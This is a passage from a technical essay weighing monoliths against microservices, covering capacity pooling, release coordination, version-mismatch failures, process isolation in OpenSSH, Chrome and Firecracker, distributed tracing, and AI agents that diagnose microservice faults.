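If all the services share one pool, only the total load matters. The averages add up to *nμ*. But when the loads are independent, a busy moment for one service often coincides with a quiet moment for another. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to *nσ*², so the standard deviation of the total is only √*n*·*σ*. The pool needs

*nμ* + *k*√*n*·*σ*

If 100 services each have an average load of 10 processor cores with a standard deviation of 5, and *k* = 3, separate machines need 100 × (10 + 15) = 2,500 cores, while the pool needs 1,000 + 150 = 1,150. The average load uses 1,000 cores either way, so pooling cuts spare capacity from 1,500 to 150 cores.

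The pool also runs short of capacity less often. If the loads follow a bell curve, each separate service is overloaded about 0.13% of the time, so at any moment there is about a 13% chance that at least one of the hundred is overloaded. The pool is overloaded only 0.13% of the time, although an overload may then affect every service at once.

The weakest assumption is that loads are independent. They tend to rise and fall together because the same people cause them. According to Facebook's *Throughput autoscaling*, the company spreads traffic so evenly that all its data centre regions have the same daily peak. If the loads of every two services have a correlation of *ρ*, the pool needs *nμ* + *kσ*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

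| Correlation between loads | Cores the pool needs | Saving compared with 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,150 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 1,495 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2,066 | 17% |
| 1 | 2,500 | None |

A regular daily peak does less harm than the table suggests, because a company can plan for it. Traffic in one Netflix region can be ten times as high at the peak as at the quietest hour, and Netflix moves other work into the quiet hours.

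The calculation also assumes that any machine can do any service's work, but only machines with a copy of the shop's search index can handle searches.

Separate programs can share a pool too, because a cloud platform can run many services on the same machines and start more copies of whichever is busy. But new copies take time to start, and until they are ready, the service has only its own spare capacity. One critical Netflix service used to take 8 to 15 minutes to recover from a tenfold spike, and a year's work cut that to three or four. InfoQ (2025) reports that Netflix's engineers consider it too expensive to keep enough machines running for the largest possible spike, so their services reject some requests instead. A divided system on shared machines therefore probably needs a capacity between the two totals. Segment's merged service got closer to the lower one because any of its processes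 could take any job at once.

### How one fault delays everyone

Suppose 50 teams each put a change into the shop's weekly release, and each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault serious enough to stop the release. The chance that the release stops is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With five teams, it would be about 5%. When a release stops, the other teams wait while somebody finds the faulty change. Their next changes pile up in the meantime, which makes the next release larger and more likely to fail.

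Uber had this problem around 2012 and 2013, when it ran mainly on two monoliths. Gluck (2020) recalls in *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* that one mistake could bring down all of Uber, and that releases were slow and often had to be rolled back. He thinks companies accept the slower calls between microservices mainly so they can release and scale the parts separately.

Teams can shorten the wait by releasing a monolith more often, with fewer changes each time, as Etsy did. But if each release takes 20 minutes and only one can happen at a time, a team can make at most 72 a day. *Continuous deployment for large monorepos* (Vestergaard and Munck, 2024) reports that Uber was making 50,000 production releases a week by March 2024, or one every 12 seconds. Many of these carried the same change to different services, so a monolith would have needed fewer. Even so, Uber's programmers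 were making 11,000 code changes a week, about one every 55 seconds.

### Mismatched versions

Separate releases create a different risk. Suppose the catalogue team starts giving prices in pence while the cart still expects pounds. The cart will try to charge £2,500 for a £25 kettle. To avoid this, the catalogue team has to offer prices in both units and remove the price in pounds only after every program that uses it has switched to pence.

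In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 failures that happened only during upgrades. They classed 82 as catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users, and found that mismatched versions caused 77 of the 123, or 63%. Ghemawat and colleagues cite this study to support their criticism of separate releases, but they slightly misdescribe it, saying that two-thirds of "over 100 catastrophic failures" came from interactions between versions.

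One mismatch was in HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. Its programs identified each type of storage by its position in a list. A developer added a new type in the middle, which moved all the later types down one place, so some numbers referred to different types in the old and new versions.

The failures came from eight open-source systems that store, move or process data. Two-thirds of the failures were in Cassandra (a database) and HDFS. The researchers searched the projects' bug reports for the word "upgrade", chose at random from the results and discarded reports about other problems. They would have missed failures that nobody reported or that people described without using that word.

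None of the eight systems is a microservice application, and only some of the mismatches resemble those that microservices create. About 60% involved stored data that one version had written and another could not handle, which can also happen in a monolith with a database. The other 40%, about 31 failures or a quarter of the whole sample, involved network messages between versions. Ghemawat and colleagues would prevent such mismatches with atomic rollouts, in which each request stays within one version of the application.

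Upgrade failures are also rare, though severe and hard to eliminate. An earlier study of 198 randomly chosen failures in distributed systems included only seven upgrade failures. Han, P C and colleagues (2026), in *UpFuzz*, built a tool that tests upgrades automatically. It found 15 previously unknown data-format mismatches in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and another database, HBase, six of which could crash a whole cluster of machines. The paper also attributes Google Cloud's large outage of June 2025 to a mismatch between the data formats of two versions of a control service.

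### Netflix, Atlassian and Uber

Netflix decided to leave its own data centres after a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days in August 2008. It announced in 2016 that it had finished moving to Amazon's cloud and had replaced a monolithic application with hundreds of microservices. Teams now made release decisions without central coordination. Netflix credited the change with faster innovation, but it also rebuilt nearly all its technology and began renting machines on demand during the seven-year move, so it is hard to tell how much dividing the application contributed.

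Netflix has since grown to thousands of services. InfoQ's *How Netflix Maps Thousands of Microservices in Real-Time* (2026) describes a system the company built because its engineers kept asking which services depended on which. Maps that were even slightly out of date were useless, since services could change several times a day. Netflix would not need such a system if it had fewer services, so the system is part of the extra work of keeping them separate.

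Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the document-sharing tool Confluence, grew from about 15 microservices in January 2016 to more than 1,300. Harris writes in *Microservices vs. monolithic architecture* that the company went from weekly updates to two or three a day, and that its teams no longer wait weeks for somebody to approve a change. At first, though, the company struggled to add features as quickly and confidently as before, and it had to build a catalogue to keep track of its services. Harris is a marketing writer at Atlassian, which now sells a tool for managing this complexity, but he also warns that a company with a single product may not need microservices.

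By 2020, Uber had around 2,200 critical microservices. Gluck recalls that engineers had to work through about 50 services belonging to 12 teams to find the cause of one problem. Some services had become distributed monoliths that engineers had to release together.

Uber responded by grouping the services into 70 domains, such as fares or map search. Other teams call a domain through a single gateway and don't need to know which services are behind it. The grouping adds logical boundaries around sets of services but keeps the physical boundaries between individual services. It also let Uber rewrite two large platforms without changing the hundreds of services that depended on them. One team adopted a related scheme for adding features to other teams' services and cut the time for a new feature from three days to three hours. People who designed the system reported these results early, when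 Uber had put only about half of the domains into practice.

The grouping did not lead Uber to merge its services generally. An Uber engineer quoted in High Scalability's *One Team at Uber is Moving from Microservices to Macroservices* said the number of services was level or falling slightly in some groups, including his own, but still growing overall. Adl Tabatabai (2023), in *Developing at Uber Scale*, counted more than 5,000 microservices and more than 4,500 engineers, or roughly one service per engineer.

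Uber's services still share code, which limits their independence. Almost 3,000 of them come from one repository, and a single change to a common library can affect them all. When Uber automated most of its releases between 2022 and 2024, a bad library change could break many services at once. Uber now releases library changes to its least important services first and stops if too many of those services have problems. Over a year of this automation, reported incidents per 1,000 code changes fell by more than half, although Vestergaard and Munck say that other projects may have contributed.

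Faults can also spread through calls. Uber's *Driving innovation at scale* reports that a failing service three calls deep could receive eight times its normal traffic because the services above it kept retrying. Traffic grows eightfold if each of three callers tries every request twice. Uber changed the rules for retrying, and in a November 2025 outage the average retry storm reached two services instead of 20.

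### How large a company needs to be

Gluck gives the most useful account of when the gains from microservices exceed the overhead. Uber's monoliths became a serious problem as it grew from tens of engineers to hundreds, and its microservices did too as it grew from hundreds to thousands. He says start-ups can reasonably hold off, and thinks microservices become clearly useful once a company has several teams and the divisions between their work are blurring. He doesn't say how many engineers a company should have before it switches.

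Other cases cast doubt on a precise number. Brown (2021), in *Deploying a monolith vs. microservices at Confluence*, recalled hearing that about 200 developers were working on Confluence, traditionally a monolith with millions of lines of code. In a talk hosted by LeadDev (2022), an Atlassian engineer explained why colleagues had turned an old monolith into a modular monolith while much of the industry was moving to microservices. Segment, by contrast, split its delivery system when it had only four engineers, and had a good reason at the time.

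The benefits of independent release probably start to exceed the overhead somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred engineers. That range is a guess based on a handful of companies' accounts of their own decisions, and these companies had usually changed their hosting and working habits too. None of them ran a monolith and microservices side by side with the same staff. The number of engineers is also only a rough guide to how many teams need to release at different times. A small team that builds an AI system from 20 components would gain little from releasing each one separately.

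Independent scaling can be useful to a team of any size, since even one programmer may need a graphics processor for one function and not for the rest. There is little evidence on how much traffic justifies it. Nuthalapati concludes from an experiment by Blinowski and colleagues that the efficiency gains may be illusory for a system without thousands of simultaneous users, as long as it can still move to a larger machine. But that experiment used an application with two functions, and a shop with a very large search index might benefit from separate scaling with far fewer customers.

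## Isolation as a lasting reason to split

A single team gains little from releasing its services separately, but it may still have good reason to run a program as two processes. If one part handles data from strangers and another holds something worth stealing, separating them can stop an attacker who takes over the first from reaching the second.

This applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under it, every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. The shop's catalogue, for example, needs to read prices and photographs but not card numbers. In a monolith, all the code runs in one process with one set of permissions, so a flaw in the code that handles photographs may expose the card numbers.

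A modular monolith has much the same weakness. Its build-time checks stop the shop's programmers from bypassing an interface, but an attacker who runs code inside the process can still read its memory directly.

### An attack on OpenSSH

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. Its server needs superuser privileges to prove the computer's identity with a secret key and to start a session for whichever user logs in. On a Unix system, these privileges allow a program to do almost anything. In early versions, the process that held them also read data from anyone on the internet who connected.

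One function in that process had an integer overflow, an error in which a number is too large for the space the program set aside for it. An attacker could send a malformed packet to trigger the error and run their own code. That code had superuser privileges, so the attacker could control the whole computer without logging in.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split the server in two. A small monitor process keeps the privileges, and an unprivileged child process handles the network traffic. The same malformed packet now gives the attacker control of only the child. The child runs under an otherwise unused account, and the only directory it can reach is empty and read-only.

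The attacker can get further only through the monitor, which accepts a short list of requests in a fixed order and shuts down if it receives anything else. It will sign data with the secret key, for instance, but none of the requests returns the key itself. After a successful login, a new child process takes over with the permissions of the user who logged in.

The attacker can still waste processor time, connect to other machines on the local network and look for errors in the monitor. But the monitor is much smaller than the server. Counting outside libraries, about two-thirds of the code now runs without special privileges. Provos and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of future flaws would no longer give an attacker superuser privileges, assuming flaws are spread evenly through the code. They also examined five known flaws and found the split would have contained all of them. One was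 in an outside compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

Splitting OpenSSH meant changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines of code and adding about 3,000. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and copying a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989, differences too small to distinguish from normal variation. The split had little effect on speed because the separated parts exchanged only occasional short requests. A later OpenSSH README describes the split as mandatory.

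### Chrome's process for every site

Chrome's division was much harder to build and has noticeable overhead. By about 2009, several browsers drew web pages in restricted processes called renderers, so that a malicious page could not easily install software on the computer. But pages from different sites could share a renderer. If a recipe site displayed the shop's account page in a frame, both might run in the same process, and only the browser's own checks would stop the recipe site from reading the customer's address.

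*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes two ways to defeat those checks. The first is to exploit a bug in the renderer. The second, a family of attacks that includes Spectre, needs no bug in the browser. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. A script can measure these traces by timing its own memory accesses, and use them to work out data from elsewhere in the same process.

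Browser makers first made clocks less precise, but attackers could build other timers or amplify the timing differences they were measuring. Changes to the JavaScript compiler slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants of the attack.

With Site Isolation, each renderer process holds pages from only one site. When a renderer requests cookies, passwords or files, a separate, privileged process checks whether that renderer's site is entitled to them. As a result, a script that reads all the memory in its process finds little data from other sites.

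The work took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code. Even the feature for finding a word on a page needed changes, because one page's text might now be in several processes. Reis and colleagues measured the effects on Windows users in October 2018.

| Measurement | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderers, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory used by the whole browser, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
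| Time until content appears, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9% to 13% across users, much less than the number of processes did, because each process did less work. Chrome lets pages from the same site share a renderer process, and it keeps a spare one ready to hide the delay of starting a new one. Going back a page slowed down more than other navigation because the page often came from the local cache, so Chrome couldn't start the process while waiting for the network.

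The Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because the attacks were severe and the other defenses were incomplete. The team also recovered some speed by removing the compiler changes, which Chrome no longer needed. In the six months before the launch, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's data. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation blocked both. These numbers are small, and some researchers had probably moved on to other kinds of bugs. Fourteen reports from the later period concerned images and media, which Chrome does not isolate.

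Mozilla reached a similar conclusion about Firefox. The Hacker News (2021) quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that only the operating system's process separation could provide the necessary protection.

Memory limits still affect how far the division goes. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome isolates all sites on desktop computers, but on Android it isolates only those that users log in to. Phones typically have less memory, so Chrome reserves isolation for the sites most likely to hold private data.

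### Strangers on the same machine

Cloud companies have an even stronger reason to isolate programs, because they run code from customers who don't know one another. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a flaw in that kernel might let one customer read another's data. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, gives stronger protection, but conventional ones are too large and slow for a function that may run for a fraction of a second.

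AWS built Firecracker to make virtual machines small enough for this work. *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* explains that each of these microVMs has little more than a network connection, storage and a one-button keyboard for shutting it down. A microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead, so thousands fit on one computer.

Brooker (2025), an engineer at AWS, says in *Seven Years of Firecracker* that the main security benefit of microVMs is a simpler boundary. A container relies on the whole Linux kernel to keep customers apart. A microVM has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the processor's protections and a much smaller program. Brooker also describes how Firecracker can reduce the overhead further by saving a running microVM and starting many copies from it, which share any memory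 that none of them has changed.

Isolation can save money here as well as cost it. If AWS couldn't trust the boundaries between customers, it would have to give each one separate hardware and lose the savings from sharing. Firecracker now runs more than 15 trillion function calls a month, according to AWS (2026).

AWS also uses it for AI agents, programs in which a model repeatedly chooses and uses tools to reach a goal. Its AgentCore service starts a separate microVM for each session with an agent and destroys it afterwards, so nothing from one customer's session remains for the next. In June 2026 AWS began offering microVMs for code written by users or AI models. AWS's *Lambda MicroVMs* explains that code running in the same place as the agent can access the agent's credentials and memory. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare also offer isolation for such code, but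 by different methods.

### Dividing customers among workers

A boundary can also limit the damage from an accident. Suppose eight copies of the shop's software serve many independent sellers, and one seller's request crashes any copy that handles it. When the first copy fails, the system sends the request to the second, and so on until all eight are down.

One solution is to divide the copies into cells, each of which serves only some of the customers. With four cells of two copies, the harmful request can disable only one cell, so a quarter of the sellers lose service. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a better arrangement for the same eight copies, or workers. Each customer still gets two workers, but the pairs overlap. There are

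8 × 7 / 2 = 28

possible pairs. Suppose the harmful customer has workers 1 and 4, and crashes both.

| Other customers' workers | Number of pairs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 and 4 | 1 | No service |
| Either 1 or 4, and one other | 12 | One worker left |
| Neither | 15 | No worker lost |

If customers are spread evenly, only about 4% lose service completely. Another 43% lose one worker and can carry on only if their programs retry failed requests on the other. The six surviving workers must also handle the extra traffic, which increases the load on each by about 29% if all pairs were equally busy.

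The protection improves quickly with more workers. Amazon's Route 53 service, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding* gives a smaller example in which each customer gets four of 50 partitions, and two randomly chosen customers have a 71% chance of sharing none. It also warns that the load may be uneven.

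All eight workers run the same program, so a team can use this method with a monolith. Segment did something similar when it merged its services but kept a separate queue for each customer at each destination. Limiting the damage from one customer's requests is therefore a good reason to run separate copies of a program, but not to split it by function.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Separate copies don't help if they all receive the same fault at once. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors business computers for signs of a break-in, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel. In July 2024 a faulty update crashed the kernel on computers around the world, 8.5 million of them according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft windows resiliency initiative crowdstrike incident* (2024). Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, writes that the outage caused billions of dollars in damage.

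Those computers were in different buildings and belonged to different organizations, but they had all installed the same update. More boundaries could have limited the damage. If Falcon had run outside the kernel, the fault might have stopped Falcon without stopping Windows. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group of computers first, it could have noticed the crashes and not sent the update to the others.

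Microsoft has pursued both changes. SecurityWeek reports that security companies in Microsoft's antivirus program must now release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private test of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel. Windows notifies the product of events such as a program opening a file, and the product can have Windows block them.

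This system became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products that use it by the end of the year, and CrowdStrike in early 2027. But moving security software out of the kernel will take longer than those dates suggest. CrowdStrike says the new system will "augment" its kernel-level protection, which implies that Falcon will keep some code there. Microsoft moved its graphics code into the kernel for speed in 1996. Its recent work goes in the opposite direction, after an outage that affected many of its largest customers.

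### When a split contains damage

A boundary limits the damage from a break-in only if the parts on either side have different privileges. The OpenSSH child can't read the secret key, so an attacker gains far less by taking over the child than by taking over the monitor. Istio's control services had nearly the same permissions, so separating them protected very little. The shop would make the same mistake if it put the cart and payment in separate processes but gave both the same database password.

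The interface also has to be narrow. If the payment service ran any database query that the cart sent it, an intruder in the cart could request every card number. An interface that only lets the cart charge a customer for a particular order is much safer. Even then, the intruder might charge for orders that nobody placed, so the payment service should use its own source of information to check that each order is real, because it can't trust what the cart sends.

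Finally, the parts must not share a dependency whose failure or compromise would affect them all. If two copies of the payment service are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. But if both need a password server that is down 0.1% of the time, payment is unavailable at least that often, and a third copy would barely help. Two AI services built on the same model could have a similar problem, since an input that misleads one may mislead the other.

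These conditions help explain which divisions developers keep even when they want faster software. OpenSSH meets the first two conditions, and its boundary adds almost no overhead because so little data crosses it. Chrome's boundary adds more, but merging the processes again would reopen Chrome to an attack against which its developers had no other adequate defense.

### More credentials and interfaces

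Critics of microservices point out that dividing a program can also make it easier to attack. The cart needs no password to call the catalogue when both run in one process, but as separate services they need a way to prove their identities, and each has an interface that other programs on the network may be able to reach. Among *n* services there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible pairs of caller and receiver, or 9,900 for 100 services. Most of these pairs never need to communicate, but somebody has to set the rules that block their calls.

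Each of Lambda's microVMs, for example, has its own web address and accepts connections from anyone with a valid bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it (*What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs*, 2026). An isolated program may also be able to send data out. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told Techstrong.it that a microVM can still reach the network, so its protection is only as good as the limits on outgoing traffic.

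There is little direct evidence on how often these extra credentials and interfaces lead to break-ins, but attackers can exploit the boundaries themselves. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in an optional method of connecting Firecracker microVMs to their simulated devices, which can be faster than the standard method. An attacker with full control of a microVM might have been able to run code on the host computer, although this required further conditions and no AWS service was affected. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports a flaw in Firecracker's jailer, a program that acts as a second barrier if an attacker escapes from a microVM. Chrome's developers have also fixed bugs that let a malicious page into another site's process.

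These flaws make isolation less reliable, but they don't mean a merged program would be safer. Without Firecracker's boundary, a customer's code would already be running on the shared computer without having to exploit a flaw. Splitting OpenSSH added about 3,000 lines of code that might contain new errors, but it also removed special privileges from most of the server. The seL4 estimate by Biggs and colleagues also supports splitting, though it leaves out any new flaws that splitting might introduce. The objection is much stronger against an application whose services all have broad access to the same data, because splitting it adds credentials and interfaces without reducing what an intruder can do.

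## Whether divided systems are easier to understand and inspect

People who call divided software easier to understand may mean that a person can understand one part of it, or can predict and explain what the whole system does. A new programmer at the shop might read the whole payment service in a few days. But to explain why one customer paid twice for a kettle, the programmer may also need to examine the cart and the order in which two messages arrived. Drexler's safeguards rely heavily on testing parts separately, but somebody also has to work out what the parts will do together.

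### Parnas's index

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text, makes extra versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The line "Copper kettle lid" also appears as "kettle lid copper" and "lid copper kettle", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

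The conventional design has one module for each step (reading, shifting, alphabetizing and printing) and a fifth to run them in order. The modules work directly on shared tables in memory. Parnas's alternative has six modules, and only one, line storage, depends on how the program stores its text. The others must call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. Parnas then listed five decisions that programmers were likely to change later.

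| Change | Modules affected when divided by step | Modules affected in Parnas's design |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different input format | One | One |
| Stop keeping every line in memory | All | One |
| Pack the characters differently | All | One |
| Store the shifted lines themselves, not an index to them | Three | One |
| Alphabetize gradually, not all at once | At least two | One |

The designs have nearly the same number of modules but differ in which decisions each module hides from the rest. Parnas called his criterion information hiding.

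Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could produce identical running programs. The benefit goes to the people who write, change and read the code, and it requires only logical boundaries. He worried that frequent calls between his modules would be slow, and suggested a tool that would merge their code when it assembled the program. He thought readers could understand his design one module at a time and the conventional one only as a whole, but he called this his "subjective judgment" and did not test it.

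Microservices that share database tables, as in a distributed monolith, repeat the conventional design.

### What a message reveals

A request between services leaves evidence that an ordinary function call does not. An engineer can record which service sent it, which function it called, when it arrived and whether it succeeded, without reading either service's code. Segment's engineers could tell which destination was failing from the queue lengths alone.

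Programmers have other ways to inspect a monolith. When it crashes, it can usually print a list of the functions that were running and which had called which. A programmer can also pause the whole process and look at anything in its memory. If payment runs as a separate process, its list shows only its own functions, and pausing it leaves the cart running.

Messages also leave out a lot. The payment service may refuse a request because of something it stored an hour earlier that isn't in the request. The clocks on two machines rarely agree exactly, so the recorded times may not show which event came first. The catalogue's log may record a price lookup but not whose checkout caused it.

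### Following a request from service to service

Distributed tracing reconstructs which call caused which. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, describe the tracing system that Google had by then used for more than two years. In the shop it would work like this:

1. A customer presses "buy", and a library in the first service gives the request a random trace number.
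2. The library starts a span, a record of one piece of work with its own number, a name, and start and end times.
3. When the cart calls payment, the library creates a span for that call and lists the cart's span as its parent. It sends the numbers with the request, so that payment's machine can add its own times.
4. Each machine writes its records to a local file.
5. A collecting program copies the records to a central database, usually within 15 seconds, and puts everything with the same trace number in one row.
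6. A viewer uses the parent numbers to draw the calls as a tree along a timeline.

Payment can't receive a request before the cart sends it, so the viewer can work out the earliest and latest times payment could have started and finished, even if the clocks disagree.

Sigelman and colleagues write that even Google's most experienced engineers "routinely guess wrong" about what makes a large service slow. One advertising team estimated that it had cut its delays by a factor of about 100 using data from Dapper, Google's tracing system. Google also used the traces to check that programs with sensitive data were not communicating with unauthorized ones. Sigelman and colleagues considered this better assurance than auditing source code.

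Dapper recorded only a sample of requests. Tracing every request raised the average delay of web search by 16%, while tracing one in 16 had no effect larger than the measurement error. Google at first traced one request in 1,024. If a fault affects *k* requests, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − (1 − 1/1024)^*k*

Google's tracing system recorded one request in 1,024 on average. If a problem affects 1,000 requests, the chance of recording at least one of them is about 62%. The chance is nearly 100% for 10,000 requests, but only 0.1% for a single request. This is enough to find out why searches are often slow, but it would almost certainly miss a single customer being charged twice. Google was therefore moving to a system that traced a larger share of requests in services with less traffic.

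Dapper's traces had other gaps. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same RPC library, so most needed no changes, but 73 applications needed extra code to pass the numbers on correctly. A few programs communicated in other ways and left no traces. To protect privacy, Dapper recorded the name of the function a program called but not the contents of the message, unless a developer chose to add them. If a service saved up several requests and wrote them to disk together, Dapper attributed all the work to just one of them.

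Dapper was not open source, but according to Chinese notes that share the paper's title, *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, its design influenced the open-source tools Zipkin and Jaeger and the later standard OpenTelemetry. Nuthalapati recommends that companies provide OpenTelemetry tracing centrally rather than leave it to each team. A common standard helps companies whose programs don't all share one library, as the programs at Google did. But any service that fails to pass on the trace number still breaks the tree, and the calls behind it look unrelated to the customer's request.

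### How long faults take to find

For *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (2018), Zhou, Peng and colleagues interviewed 16 engineers about 13 systems, which ranged in size from 50 to more than 1,000 services. The engineers described 22 faults and estimated how long each had taken to find and fix, checking their estimates with colleagues and against company records.

| Services involved in the fault | Number of faults | Average hours |
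|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 8 |
| Two | 2 | 20 |
| Three | 3 | 40 |
| More than three | 10 | 41 |

These averages come from the times listed for each fault. The paper's own text gives 9.5 hours for one service and 48 for more than three.

The boundaries may not have caused all of the increase. Several of the single-service faults were simple, such as a price in the wrong French format, and would have been quick to fix in any program. Ten of the 22 faults came from interactions between services, such as messages arriving in an unexpected order. The researchers and engineers considered these faults specific to microservices. That seems too strong, since a monolith that does several things at once can also do them in the wrong order.

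Zhou and colleagues then built TrainTicket, a booking application with 41 services, and reproduced all the faults in it. Six graduate students tried to find and fix them with different tools. For nine of the interaction faults, the average times were:

| Tool | Hours |
|---|---|
| Plain text logs | 6.1 |
| Searchable logs with charts | 4.4 |
| Traces | 3.2 |
| Side-by-side comparison of successful and failed traces | 2.1 |

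Only one student tried each combination of fault and tool, so differences in skill between students may explain some of the improvement. Still, all nine faults took less time with traces than with plain logs.

The students failed on two faults in the system's settings, whichever tool they used. In one, two memory limits conflicted, and the platform sometimes shut programs down.

Another fault made the application refuse some bookings while an administrator was checking tickets at a station. The trace of a failed booking matched the trace of a successful one at every service. The student saw a difference only after adding information about the service's internal state, including which region the administrator was checking. To think of adding it, the student had to know the application well enough to suspect that the administrator mattered.

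### Code quality after a migration

Many companies divide an old program because they expect the parts to be easier to maintain. *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners* (Nogueira, Felizardo and colleagues, 2024) found that 81% of 53 practitioners, most of them in Brazil, gave this as a reason.

*Does Migrating a Monolithic System to Microservices Decrease the Technical Debt?* (Lenarduzzi, Lomio and colleagues, 2019) studied one such migration over four years. Technical debt is work that programmers put off, making later changes harder. Two teams moved five business processes from an Italian company's 12-year-old, 280,000-line bookkeeping system into microservices. The researchers ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for problems and estimates the time needed to fix them, on every change before and after the migration began.

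Technical debt rose whenever the teams created a service, because they copied code out of the monolith and cleaned it up later. Overall, though, debt grew about 90% more slowly after the migration began than before. All 11 employees in a group interview thought debt had fallen. But the software architect and project manager said development costs had risen by more than 20%, because a distributed system takes more work to build.

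The teams might have made much of this improvement by cleaning up the same code inside the monolith, which still contained most of the business processes when the study ended. SonarQube also mainly checks the code within each program, so it is better at detecting problems in the parts than in the connections between them. For instance, the teams had put off building a proper gateway for their services, which is not the kind of problem it checks for. *Accumulation and Prioritization of Architectural Debt in Three Companies Migrating to Microservices* mentions another such problem, in which developers keep a poorly defined interface so that old functions still work.

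The evidence on comprehension is thin, because neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lenarduzzi and colleagues gave programmers the same application as a monolith and as microservices and tested how well they understood each. These studies suggest that small services are pleasant to work on and that faults involving several of them take a long time to find, but they don't show how much of either effect comes from the boundaries between services.

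### AI agents that look for faults

AI agents may make these searches much easier. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 microservice faults. The agents received measurements and, in most cases, traces and logs. They had to name the service, running copy or machine at fault. A random guess would be right 5.5% of the time.

Simple programs that left the investigation to the model gave the right answer first in 65% to 77% of cases, averaged over mid-priced models. Published agents whose designers had fixed some of the steps in advance did so in 16% to 53%, and statistical methods in 6% to 39%. The best single run reached 89%, at about 26 cents and under five minutes per fault, not counting the repair, which an engineer would still have to make. The test left out some of the strongest current models, so better results may already be possible.

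One case shows why fixed steps did badly. A wrong setting had cut the cart off from an inventory service, which received no requests and so reported no errors. One published agent followed the chain of calls, looked only at the calls each service received, and stopped at the cart. The simple programs found the answer in the cart's log, where lines about refused connections had risen from 43 to 609.

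These percentages apply only to faults that leave evidence. Bi and colleagues screened 542 possible cases and excluded 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault in the records.

Naming the right service is also easier than explaining what happened. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 models on 754 cases from two microservice applications. GPT-5, an older model, named the correct cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33% of cases on one application and 29% on the other. Neither test included a monolith. An agent could inspect a monolith's code and memory directly, so AI may make both kinds of system easier to examine.

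### Choosing what has to cross

The cart that read pence as pounds charged £2,500 for a £25 kettle. If it sends the payment service only a total, the message log will show the wrong amount but not the reason for it. The log will also show the mix-up if the interface requires the order number, unit price and currency. Logs of messages between services help explain a fault only if the messages contain the relevant information, which the interface's designers can largely control. They have less control when the parts are AI models, whose messages may not reveal the reasoning behind them.

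The shop could write the same log at the interface between two modules of a monolith and avoid the network calls. That may well be enough for finding accidental bugs, and it fits the Istio developers' claim that debugging became easier after they merged their services. But a log inside a monolith is complete only if all the code goes through the interfaces, and an intruder's code won't do that. If payment runs as a separate process with its own database, an engineer can record every request to it from outside. A physical boundary is therefore most useful for inspection when the inspector doesn't trust the code.

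## Keeping modules separate inside one running program

A company's own programmers can ignore the interfaces inside a monolith when they are in a hurry, just as an intruder's code can. A modular monolith needs a way to stop them that doesn't depend on a network. Teams use the programming language's visibility rules, automatic checks on which modules use which, separate ownership of data, and tests that run one module at a time.

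### Where the compiler stops helping

Spring Modulith is a toolkit for dividing Java programs into modules. Suppose the shop's code has separate folders, which Java calls packages, for the catalogue, the cart and payment. Spring Modulith treats each package as a module. If a programmer restricts a class (a unit of code) to its own package, the compiler rejects any use of it from outside.

This works until the catalogue team sorts its code into sub-packages, perhaps one for prices and one for stock. Classes in the sub-packages must be public for the main catalogue package to use them, which lets the cart use them too. Spring's *Fundamentals* acknowledges that the compiler is not much use in preventing such references.

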